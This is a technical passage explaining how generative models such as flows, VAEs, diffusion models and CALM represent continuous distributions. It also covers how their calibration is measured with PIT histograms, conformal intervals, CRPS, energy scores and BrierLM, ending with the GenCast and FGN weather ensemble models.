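*Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, dates the decline of interest in flows to 2021 and 2022, when diffusion models overtook them, and credits TarFlow with the revival. TarFlow was the first model to score below 3 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, but the version with the best likelihood does not produce the best pictures. To get good pictures, Zhai and colleagues had to train on images with added noise of about six brightness levels out of 255, about twenty times as much as dequantisation adds. The model then generates noisy images, and a separate step removes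 the noise.

With this step, the model loses its main advantage. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exact density now applies to noisy images, not to the clean ones that users see. Training a similar flow on clean CIFAR-10 images worsened its FID from 6.55 to 40.83 (lower is better). The paper's own flow learns to produce images at every noise level, including zero, so it needs no separate denoising. It gives exact densities for clean images and reached an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, against 4.89 for a comparable flow that needed denoising. A larger diffusion model from 2022 scored 1.36.

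*STARFlow-V* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a flow to generate 480p video. It multiplies together the density of each frame given the earlier ones, much as a language model multiplies token probabilities. This is probably the most direct counterexample to the 2021 statement. However, a separately trained autoencoder first compresses the video, so the density is over slightly noisy latent vectors. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026), on molecules, avoids this kind of compression because it would make the density inexact.

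### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a latent vector z from a bell curve, and a decoder network turns it into a distribution over images. The decoder can learn to put the ball on the left when z is negative and on the right when z is positive. The density of an image is an average over all latent vectors:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

This integral is also intractable. The model therefore has an encoder network that looks at an image and outputs a bell curve q(z | x) over the latent vectors that could have produced it. Training maximises a lower bound:

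log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The average is over latent vectors drawn from q. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the encoder's distribution for differing from the original bell curve. If the encoder gives frames with the ball on the right a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 1.18 bits, slightly more than the one bit needed to record which way the ball went.

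The true log-likelihood exceeds the bound by the divergence between q and the correct distribution over latent vectors. This divergence is unknown, so a poor score can result from a poor decoder or from a poor encoder alone.

Today, VAEs mostly compress images for other generators. For this purpose, *GIVT* (Tschannen, Eastwood and Mentzer, 2023) combines squared error with a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss, and adjusts the weight of the KL term. This improves the images, but the resulting loss is no longer a bound on the likelihood.

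### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Flow matching is a closely related method with a simpler formula. During training, it mixes an image x₀ with random noise x₁:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network v sees only the mixture and t, and it learns to predict the direction from the image to the noise by minimising

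‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Ordinary diffusion models use a different mixing formula and predict the noise itself, also with squared error. To generate an image, a flow-matching model goes through these steps:

1. Draw pure noise and set t = 1.
2. Use the network to predict the direction from image to noise.
3. Move a small step in the opposite direction and lower t.
4. Repeat until t = 0.

Many diffusion samplers also add a little fresh noise after each step.

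### Why the ball does not end up in the middle

A diffusion network also predicts an average, because it trains on squared error. But it averages only over the outcomes that could have led to the current noisy mixture, and this set shrinks as the noise decreases.

Suppose the ball stops at exactly −1 or +1 with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, the average outcome given a noisy position x_t is

tanh((1 − t) x_t / t²)

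For pure noise this is 0, halfway between the two outcomes. At later steps, even a small lean to one side counts as evidence for that side. Here is a sample that starts at a noise value of 0.5 and takes four steps:

| Noise share t | Current position | Average outcome given this position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

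Each step moves the position part of the way to the current average. A sample that starts at −0.5 takes the mirror-image path and ends at −1. Positive starting values lead to the right and negative values to the left, so half of the samples end on each side and none in the middle. With only one step from t = 1 to t = 0, every sample would end at 0, so the result would be blurred again.

If the ball went right 70% of the time, the first average would be +0.4 instead of 0, so some samples that start slightly negative would end up on the right. With a perfect network and small enough steps, exactly 70% of samples would end there.

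de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues (2026), in *Flowing with Confidence*, describe critical times at which a sample commits to one of several outcomes. In this example, positions near the centre move towards it until t falls to about 0.62 and away from it afterwards. The researchers expect trained networks to be least reliable around such times. A small error there can change how many samples go left, although every finished picture still looks sharp.

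A network that predicts a continuous vector in a single step does not commit gradually in this way. *Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) reports that training a language model to predict the next token's vector with squared error alone led to averaging and collapse. The model needed an additional loss that rewards predictions for being closer to the right token than to others.

### Getting a density from a diffusion model

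Diffusion and flow-matching models can also provide a density, at a higher cost. One runs the generation steps in reverse, from a finished image x₀ to the noise x₁ that would have produced it, and tracks how much the learned movement spreads out nearby points along the way:

log p(x₀) = log p₁(x₁) + ∫ div v(x_t, t) dt

Here p₁ is the density of the noise, and the integral runs from t = 0 to t = 1. The divergence, div v, is the rate at which a small volume around the point grows. It is the continuous counterpart of the determinant in a normalising flow.

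To compute the divergence, one adds up the derivative of each output number with respect to the matching input number. An image with 12,288 numbers needs about as many passes through the network, at every step. The usual shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, multiplies the matrix of derivatives by a random vector from both sides, which takes a single pass. If the matrix is

| | |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |

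the sum of its diagonal is 5. The random vector (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3, so the estimate is right on average but not each time.

*Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, calls this random error negligible in practice. *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) treats it as large enough to justify removing, and trains a second network to predict the divergence directly. On image datasets and other density problems, the network's estimates were faster and varied less than Hutchinson's. Unlike Hutchinson's, though, they are not guaranteed to be right on average, because they depend on how well the network has learned.

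### Continuous vectors in place of tokens

A model can also generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and can do so without tokens if something else replaces the softmax.

GIVT predicts a mixture of Gaussians instead of token probabilities. A VAE first turns the image into a sequence of vectors. For each next vector of d numbers, a transformer outputs the parameters of a mixture with k components, 2kd + k values in total. With 16 components and 16 numbers per vector, this is 528 values, far fewer than the number of logits a language model outputs. The model is trained with the ordinary log loss and gives every vector an explicit density, so Tschannen and colleagues could carry over several methods from language models. Scaling the standard deviations works like a temperature, and beam search keeps the sequences with the highest density so far. Top-k sampling has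 no equivalent because there is no finite list of tokens to choose from.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) object in *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* that a fixed number of components limits which distributions the model can represent. They argue that a model needs only a training loss and a way to draw samples to handle a distribution, and that diffusion provides both, as the softmax does. In their model, MAR, the transformer outputs a vector that summarises the known parts of the image. A small network then uses this vector to turn noise into the next piece in about 100 steps. Both networks learn together from the squared error of the predicted noise. Because the second network is small, its steps take only about 10% of the running time.

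In the main comparison, without guidance, MAR had an FID (lower is better) of 3.50 with the diffusion head and 8.79 with a softmax over discrete codes. Most of this gain came from changing the tokenizer that compresses the images, because the diffusion head still scored 7.82 when it used the discrete tokenizer's vectors before rounding. A MAR model with 208 million parameters also beat a GIVT model with 304 million, at 3.48 against 5.67.

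Recent successors show where diffusion heads struggle. Xu, He and Ke (2026), in *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation*, tested them on raw pixels without a VAE. They compared two image sizes, each split into 256 patches, with a diffusion model that generates all patches together:

| Numbers per patch | FID, patch by patch | FID, all patches together |
|---|---|---|
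| 48 | 4.06 | 3.55 |
| 768 | 7.68 | 4.56 |

The number of steps was the same, so the wider gap comes from the size of the patches. Errors also accumulate, because the model trains on real patches but generates each new patch from its own earlier ones. Adding noise to the training inputs had already improved the second result from 9.94 to 7.68. Xu and colleagues then had the head predict a shorter vector, which a decoder turns into pixels, and trained the model on inputs passed through the same decoder. With these changes, their largest model reached an FID of 1.94.

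*RAE-AR* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with vectors from image-recognition networks. Each of these vectors has 768 numbers, compared with 16 from an ordinary VAE, and the FID was 15.1 or worse instead of 3.2. Normalising the vectors and adding noise during training removed most of the difference. A diffusion head can in principle represent any distribution over such vectors, but some distributions are evidently hard for a small network to learn.

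### What each family offers

| | Drawing a sample | Density of a given outcome | Probability of a stated event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising flow | Patch by patch in TarFlow | Exact, one pass | Count samples |
| VAE | One decoder pass | Lower bound, one pass through encoder and decoder | Count samples |
| Diffusion or flow matching | Often 100 passes or more | Estimate with about as many passes, exact divergence thousands of times dearer | Count samples |
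| Transformer with diffusion head | One transformer pass per piece or group, plus about 100 small ones | Possible by integrating the head's divergence for each piece | Count samples |
| Transformer with mixture head | One pass per vector | Exact for the latent vectors, one pass | Exact for simple ranges of the next vector, otherwise count samples |

The last column is almost the same for every model. Even when a model gives an exact density, the probability that the ball goes left is an integral over every frame that shows it on the left, which no computer can evaluate. We have to estimate it by generating frames and counting how many show the ball on the left. If the true probability is 30%, the typical error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 samples and 1.4 with 1,000. Language models also require sampling when the event concerns a whole story instead of the next token.

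### Is a sampler enough?

Statisticians call a distribution explicit if they can compute its density and implicit if they can only draw samples from it. Li and colleagues hold that a loss and a sampler are enough, which makes implicit distributions acceptable. They also conclude from MAR's better FID that diffusion is more effective than a softmax at modeling distributions.

Good samples are weak evidence that a model has learned the right distribution, because samples can look realistic even when their proportions are wrong. The 2015 adversarial network drew sharp frames but represented only one future per clip. The training loss gives a better argument for diffusion. As de Kruiff and colleagues note, this squared-error loss has a unique optimum, at which the samples follow the data distribution, so it rewards getting the proportions right. Measurements are still needed to show how close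 a trained network comes to that optimum.

A sampler is enough to estimate the chance of an event, an average or a range, and an exact density would add little. Someone who wants to know where to stand to catch the ball can generate 200 continuations and see where the ball goes in each. Sampling becomes impractical for rare events. If an event happens once in 10,000 cases, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 samples will show it.

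Other uses do need a density, such as file compression and correcting a model's samples when the right proportions are known from elsewhere. In chemistry, for example, the laws of physics give the relative probability of any two shapes of a molecule. If a model generates a shape twice as often as it should, researchers can give each of those samples half the weight, but only if they know the model's density. Ruscio and colleagues corrected their flow's samples this way for chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids. The distance between the energies of the corrected samples and those from a physical simulation was 3.4, compared with 10.8 for an earlier flow.

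They also cite training with rewards as an advantage of flows. Common methods for training language models this way compare a response's probability under the new and old versions of the model. Flows provide the ratio of these probabilities directly, whereas developers of diffusion models have to use substitutes.

Neither samples nor densities show whether a particular output is trustworthy. De Kruiff and colleagues point out that a model can produce a broken figure or an impossible crystal with no sign that anything is wrong. They don't think likelihood solves this, since a model can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Ensembles can help but multiply the computation. Their own method adds learned noise to the network's weights and calculates how much that noise would change the movement at each step, which yields a score for every sample in a single run. Discarding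 samples with poor scores improved the quality of images and the stability of crystals. However, the score doesn't give the probability that the ball goes left, and estimating that still takes many samples.

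## How can the calibration of a continuous prediction be measured?

For a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the simplest check is interval coverage. A forecaster gives ranges that should each contain the outcome with 90% probability. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 90% of the outcomes will fall within their ranges over many forecasts. The forecast has to be a range because any exact value has zero probability.

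Suppose a model uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm to forecast where a ball will stop, but the true stopping points have a standard deviation of 10 cm around the same centre. The model's 90% interval extends 8.2 cm on each side of the centre and contains only 59% of the stopping points, so the model is overconfident.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels together instead of one interval at a time. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to the one that occurred:

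u = F(y)

Here y is the outcome, and F(y) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than y. If a forecast gives a 30% probability to temperatures up to 18 degrees and the outcome is exactly 18, the PIT is 0.3. When the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes have a PIT below 0.1, another tenth have one between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A histogram of many PIT values is then flat.

According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U-shaped PIT histogram often means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a triangle that they are systematically too high or too low. For the overconfident model, 41% of the PIT values lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of the 10% expected from a calibrated model.

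If a model provides only samples, the rank of the outcome among them can replace the PIT. With nine samples, the outcome has ten possible ranks, which are equally likely if it behaves like one more sample. In the lowest and highest ranks, the outcome falls outside the range of the samples, so even a perfect model's nine samples contain the outcome within their range only 80% of the time.

A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre that changed every time. Four forecasters predicted them:

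| Forecaster | Outcomes within the 90% interval | Average width of that interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: states the correct curve | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological: ignores the changing centre | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused: mixes the correct curve with a shifted one | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's: is too high, too low or too wide, at random | 89.5% | 3.62 |

All four PIT histograms looked flat. Every single forecast by Hamill's forecaster is wrong, but the errors almost cancel over many forecasts.

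### Recalibrated intervals

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct a model by relabelling its probabilities. If only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes fall below the model's 95% point, they relabel it as the 80% point. They do this for all levels at once by fitting a rising curve to the PIT values.

The method can also correct a forecast's shape. Suppose a ball stops at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a model always forecasts a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The PIT is then always 0.16 or 0.84. The fitted curve jumps from 0 to 50% at 0.16 and from 50% to 100% at 0.84, so the corrected forecast puts half its probability at −1 and half at +1. This works only because the model makes the same error every time. The curve depends on the stated probability alone, so it can't correct errors that differ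 between inputs and cancel out overall.

Kuleshov and colleagues measure calibration error by adding up the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies at several confidence levels. On one dataset, recalibration lowered this error from 0.205 to 0.017 for a neural network. On another, the error of a linear model rose slightly, from 0.053 to 0.057. For a network that estimates the distance to every pixel in a photograph, the error fell from 0.055 to 0.024.

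### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction builds intervals around the output of any model, including one that gives only a single guess. For example, one can measure how far the model's guesses were from the outcomes on 99 held-out throws. The interval for the next throw then extends from the new guess by the 90th smallest of these errors in each direction.

If the new throw is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. In general, with n held-out examples and a target of 1 − α, one uses the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves that the coverage is then at least k/(n + 1). The proof requires the examples to be exchangeable, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental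 Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in every order. It requires no assumptions about the model or the shape of its errors.

The guarantee holds only on average. If half the throws are on a smooth floor and half on carpet, the intervals might contain 80% of the outcomes on the floor and 100% on the carpet. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller et al., 2025) stresses that no method can guarantee correct coverage for every input without strong assumptions. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict from the input whether the interval will contain the outcome. If the classifier gets a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 90%, coverage must depend on the input. In the example, a classifier that predicted the true coverage on each surface would improve the score by 0.01, the average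 squared gap between the true coverage and 90%. A weaker classifier would improve it less or not at all, so the test can't rule out that coverage varies with the input.

The guarantee can also fail when conditions change. According to *CLEAR* (2025), some conformal methods fail catastrophically after slight departures from exchangeability. For time series, where order matters, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) derives a weaker guarantee of the target coverage minus three error terms.

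A method can have correct coverage and still be nearly useless. For example, one that outputs the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage. When the ball stops at either −1 or +1, a guess of 0 always has an error of 1, so the conformal interval runs from −1 to +1 and includes all the points in between, where the ball never stops.

### A score for one number

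The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures calibration and sharpness together:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent samples from the forecast, and E is the average over those samples. A lower score is better. The first term is smaller when samples are close to the outcome, and the second offsets the distance that comes from spreading the forecast to reflect real uncertainty.

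For the ball that stops at −1 or +1 with equal probability, an even forecast over the two places is on average 1 away from the outcome. Two of its samples are also 1 apart on average, so its score is 1 − ½ = 0.5. A forecast without any spread scores its absolute error:

| Forecast | Ball stops at −1 | Ball stops at +1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances of −1 and +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
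| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The CRPS is also the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. At any threshold between −1 and +1, the even forecast gives a 50% chance that the ball stops below it, so the Brier score is 0.25. Multiplying this by the interval's length of 2 again gives a CRPS of 0.5.

Two samples are enough for an estimate that is right on average. For a ball at +1, the even forecast produces two samples at −1 a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of 2. All other pairs give 0, so the average is 0.5.

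In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the CRPS distinguished between the forecasters that coverage could not tell apart. The ideal forecaster scored 0.56, Hamill's 0.61, the unfocused one 0.63 and the climatological one 0.78. Only average scores are meaningful, because a bad forecast can win on a single outcome. When the ball goes right, a forecaster who was certain of 0.6 scores 0.4 and beats the even forecast, despite having ruled out that outcome. The CRPS also has the same unit as the outcome, so its value is 100 times larger when the outcome is measured in centimetres than in metres.

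### Two pixels and the energy score

The energy score extends the CRPS to vectors by replacing absolute differences with straight-line distances:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

It needs only samples, so it works for models that can't compute a density, and it is strictly proper.

Vectors bring a new problem, because every entry can be calibrated while the joint forecast is wrong. For the one-pixel ball that appears on the left or the right with equal probability, one forecast might always show exactly one ball, while another decides independently for each pixel:

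| Forecast | Chance of a ball at each pixel | CRPS, both pixels added | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball, left or right | 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Each pixel independent | 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Checks on single pixels can't distinguish these forecasts. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) makes the same point about checking the PIT of each variable separately. The energy score does differ between the forecasts.

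In a whole frame, however, the difference almost disappears. Suppose the two pixels belong to a frame with 12,286 other values. Each of these has random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of full brightness, and both models forecast its distribution correctly. Both energy scores are then about 7.9 and differ by about 0.000008. The true distribution still has the best expected score, but the difference is too small to reveal the error in practice.

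The PIT doesn't carry over directly to vectors either, as *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) notes. If two numbers are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the forecast probability that neither exceeds its observed value is the product of the two observed values. Even for a perfect forecast, that product is below 0.25 about 60% of the time. *Copula Calibration* (2013) proposes an extension that replaces each product with the forecast probability of a product at least that low. A product of 0.25 then becomes 0.60, and the histogram of a perfect forecast is flat again.

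### Every check needs a chosen event

In practice, one reduces each vector to a single number and checks that number's calibration. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) argue in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* that almost any summary will do, such as the average of the entries, their variance or a measure of their dependence. One calculates the summary for the outcome and for every sample, then plots a histogram of the outcome's rank among the samples over many forecasts. For the two pixels, the total brightness is enough to reveal the miscalibration. The real total is always 1, but a quarter of the independent forecast's samples have a total of 0 and another quarter have 2. The outcome's rank is therefore near the middle too often, which gives the histogram a hump.

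A single summary of all the entries in a prediction can fail to detect poor calibration. One older proposal counts how many samples are no higher than the outcome in every entry. With 20 independent entries, a given sample meets this condition about once in a million cases, so nearly all the counts are tied. Breaking the ties at random makes the histogram flat, however bad the forecast is. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend using several simple summaries that each test something different.

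The strongest form of calibration requires that, whenever a model issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow exactly that distribution. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) calls this very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes. Even for a single number, the available tests are weaker and check one threshold or one quantile at a time.

Resin and colleagues construct a forecaster that passes all the usual tests of this kind but still gives wrong probabilities. It issues six different forecasts for an outcome of 1, 2 or 3. One of them gives 60%, 20% and 20%, when the true chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. A test at the threshold between 2 and 3 groups this forecast with two others that also give an 80% chance of a 1 or 2. The true chances of a 1 or 2 in these three cases are 90%, 80% and 70%, which average 80%, so the test does not detect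 the error.

Confidence calibration of language models has a similar gap because it tests only the probability of the top answer. Images have no vocabulary to define the events to test, so someone has to choose a quantity, such as the position of the ball or the total brightness. A model that is calibrated for one quantity may not be for another.

### Training a language model without a softmax

CALM, an October 2025 model by Shao and colleagues at Tencent, predicts vectors that each represent four tokens, instead of predicting the tokens themselves. It shows how far sample-based scores can replace token probabilities. Each vector has 128 numbers, from which a decoder recovers over 99.9% of the tokens. Ten numbers would have been enough for that, but then a slight error in the vector could have produced unrelated text. The researchers therefore trained the encoder and decoder with noise,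 so that the decoder still works when each number is off by about 0.3.

A transformer reads the tokens so far and summarises them in a vector. A small network combines it with random noise and outputs the next 128 numbers in a single pass. A decoder turns these numbers into four tokens, and the process repeats. Different noise gives a different continuation, so the network can draw samples, but it doesn't output the probabilities needed to compute a log loss.

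Shao and colleagues trained the network with the energy score instead. At each step, the network draws eight vectors, and the loss compares them with 100 noisy versions of the correct vector. The second term of the score rewards spread among the eight vectors. Without it, the network would get the lowest loss by always producing the same central vector.

The energy score is strictly proper when its distances are raised to any power between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the score depends only on the forecast's mean and not on its spread, as with squared error. This made a large difference in an experiment, where the model trained with a power of 2 scored zero on the researchers' test, compared with 4.70 for a power of 1.

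*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) describes an earlier image model, EAR, that also trains on the energy score without computing densities.

### BrierLM: counting matches

The energy score can't compare models that use different encoders, because doubling every number in the vectors would double the score. Shao and colleagues needed a measure that applies to any language model, and they found a way to estimate the Brier score from two samples. Let y be the real next token, and let x₁ and x₂ be the tokens from two independent samples:

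score = [x₁ = y] + [x₂ = y] − [x₁ = x₂]

Each bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. A sample matches y with probability P(y), and two samples match each other with probability Σ P(x)², so the average is

2P(y) − Σ P(x)²

This is one minus the Brier penalty summed over all tokens, so higher is better. If "lion" follows 70% of the time and "cheetah" 30%, a model with exactly these probabilities scores 0.58 on average. A model that always writes "lion" matches the real token more often, but its samples always match each other, so it scores only 0.40.

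The full measure, BrierLM, applies this to sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, takes the geometric mean of the four scores and multiplies it by 100. Conventional language models can also produce samples, so the researchers could compare BrierLM with the usual cross-entropy while training their baselines. The correlation was −0.966, or −0.991 for rankings alone, and is negative because a lower cross-entropy is better. This is good evidence that BrierLM tracks general progress, but weaker evidence that it tracks small differences between finished models, since checkpoints from early and late in training differ a lot on almost any measure.

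The main results compare CALM with ordinary transformers trained on the same collection of text:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | Compute per token (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-S | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Transformer-M | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Transformer-L | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
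| CALM-L | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM-M scored slightly lower than the smallest transformer but took 44% less compute to train and 34% less to run. CALM-XL came close to the largest transformer with 37% less compute per token. Its advantage in training was small, because a transformer with the same training compute would score about 8.4, based on linear interpolation between the two larger transformers.

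CALM saves compute by generating four tokens at a time. When each vector stood for only one token, it needed more compute than a conventional model and performed worse. Giving up the softmax therefore makes the model worse, but the shorter sequences more than make up for this. All these models are small by current standards.

Matching samples can also replace the temperature setting. Drawing two samples and keeping them only when they agree squares each outcome's probability and rescales the results, as a temperature of 0.5 does. The probability of "lion" rises from 70% to 84%. Most pairs of four-token samples disagree, so Shao and colleagues also developed an approximation that looks for matches within a larger batch. This approximation needed about 200 samples per step to imitate a temperature of 0.5.

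### Why matching fails for raw images

BrierLM works because CALM's vectors decode into tokens, and different vectors can decode into the same tokens. The vectors themselves are almost never identical, so comparing them directly would make all three brackets 0 and give every model the same score.

Stored images have finitely many possible values, but two samples may still almost never match exactly. If noise makes four levels equally likely for each of 12,288 colour values, the chance of an exact match is about one in 10^7,398. Exact matches are also rare for long texts. In one of CALM's smaller versions, the score was 21.8 out of 100 for single tokens but 1.25 for sequences of four tokens.

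One can still count matches after sorting the images into categories. If a program labels each generated video "left" or "right", two samples and the real video often share a label, and the same formula gives a proper score for the ball's direction. But this score does not measure the rest of the frame, and it is only as reliable as the program that assigns the labels. The energy score needs no categories and covers the whole frame, but noise in thousands of pixels can hide an error in the ball's direction.

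## How well do weather and video models express their uncertainty?

The best weather models give well-calibrated forecasts of millions of continuous quantities, at least in every check that researchers have found practical. There is much less evidence about video models, and most of it concerns whether a model's uncertainty is higher when its videos are wrong, rather than whether the model gives each possible future the right probability.

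### Ensemble forecasts

Weather services know the current state of the atmosphere only approximately, and small errors in the starting point can grow into large ones within days. They therefore run many forecasts of the same period. The whole set is called an ensemble and each forecast a member. If it rains in Paris on Tuesday in 15 of 50 members, the forecast probability of rain is 30%. (Unlike the ensembles of language models described earlier, a weather ensemble can come from a single model.)

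The usual standard of comparison is ENS, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It consists of 50 physics simulations that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather.

One common check on an ensemble compares its spread with its error. The spread is the typical distance of the members from their average, and the error is the typical distance of that average from the real outcome:

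spread/skill ratio = √(average variance of the members) / √(average squared error of their mean)

If the real weather behaves like one more member, the spread and the error are almost equal, so the ratio of spread to error is close to 1. With 50 members, the error should be about 1% larger than the spread, which researchers can correct for. If the members typically differ from their average by 1 degree but the average is typically wrong by 2 degrees, the ratio is 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident.

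A model can have a ratio of 1 and still be seriously wrong about its uncertainty. Suppose half of all days are calm, with a typical error of 1 degree, and half are stormy, with a typical error of about 2.6 degrees. An ensemble with a spread of 2 degrees every day has a ratio of about 1, even though its spread doesn't show which days are hard to predict. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the distribution has the right shape. If a ball stops at −1 or +1 with equal probability, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a ratio of 1, even though it peaks at 0, where the ball never stops.

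A rank histogram shows how often the outcome takes each rank among the members, which can reveal errors in the shape of the predicted distribution. With 50 members, each of the 51 ranks should occur about 2% of the time. If the members' standard deviation is half what it should be, the outcome falls outside their range about 27% of the time instead of 4%, and the histogram is U-shaped. For the ball, the bell curve produces a histogram with two spikes.

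### GenCast

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presents GenCast, a Google DeepMind diffusion model trained on 40 years of reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics model. GenCast represents the global weather as 84 maps of 720 by 1,440 points, or about 87 million numbers in total. The maps cover quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights.

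The model generates the weather 12 hours ahead from the current state and the one before it, then uses the result as input for the next step. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. The chain rule applies as it does in a language model, but each step draws a whole state of the atmosphere instead of a token. Starting from different noise gives a different ensemble member. An earlier version of the paper, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), reports 39 passes through the network per step, so one forecast takes 1,170 passes, or about eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

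The researchers tested GenCast on the weather of 2019. They also built a version with the same network design that predicts a single state, without diffusion, and made an ensemble by randomly changing its starting conditions. They compared the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of both models with that of ENS on 1,320 targets, each a combination of a quantity, a height and a time ahead:

| | CRPS compared with ENS | Spread/skill ratio | Rank histograms |
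|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Better on 97.2% of targets | Slightly below 1 | Mostly flat |
| Version without diffusion | Better or competitive on 82% | Well below 1 | U-shaped |

ENS was also well calibrated, so GenCast's advantage lies mainly in sharper and more accurate forecasts. The version without diffusion scores well on CRPS but is consistently overconfident, and its ensemble members are blurry, as expected from a network that predicts an average. Varying the starting point of such a network doesn't make it a good model of the possible futures.

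Like checks on single pixels, these scores treat each location separately, so they can miss errors in how locations are linked. To detect these errors, Price and colleagues calculated the average and maximum of each quantity over regions 120 to 3,828 kilometres across, and scored the forecasts of those numbers. GenCast beat ENS on 98.1% of the averages and 97.6% of the maxima. Price and colleagues also converted wind speeds at 5,344 wind farms into power and added up the power within each region. GenCast's CRPS for the regional totals was about 20% better than ENS's up to two days ahead.

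Small probabilities matter most for dangerous weather. If preparing for a cyclone costs a hundredth of the loss from being unprepared, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 1%. The earlier paper measured how much someone making this decision gains by using a forecast instead of long-run averages. GenCast's forecasts were worth 11% more than those of ENS one day ahead and 106% more five days ahead. But a 50-member ensemble can't express a probability of 1%, since each member counts for 2%. An event with a true probability of 1% has a 61% chance of appearing in none of the members.

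### Joint forecasts from separate scores

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCast's successor, a functional generative network (FGN). At each step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and uses them to adjust settings in every layer of the network, in the same way at every location. It then produces the next state in one pass.

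| | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Network passes per step | 39 | 1 |
| Size | 57 million parameters | Four models of 180 million each |
| Time for a 15-day forecast | 8 minutes | Under 1 minute |

The four models differ only in their random starting weights and training runs, and each supplies 14 of the 56 members. Differences between the models represent epistemic uncertainty, while the 32 random numbers represent aleatoric uncertainty.

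FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets for 2023 weather, by 6.5% on average. Its spread/skill ratio stayed close to 1 at all lead times, while GenCast's calibration was slightly worse during the first five to seven days. The comparison used an operational version of GenCast that was somewhat less well calibrated than the one in the 2024 paper. FGN also predicted cyclone tracks three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead.

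FGN trains only on the CRPS of single numbers, which does not reward correct links between locations, as the example of the one-pixel ball showed. Surprisingly, it still beat GenCast by 8.7% on regional averages and 7.5% on regional maxima. It was also better at wind speed, which depends on two separately predicted wind components.

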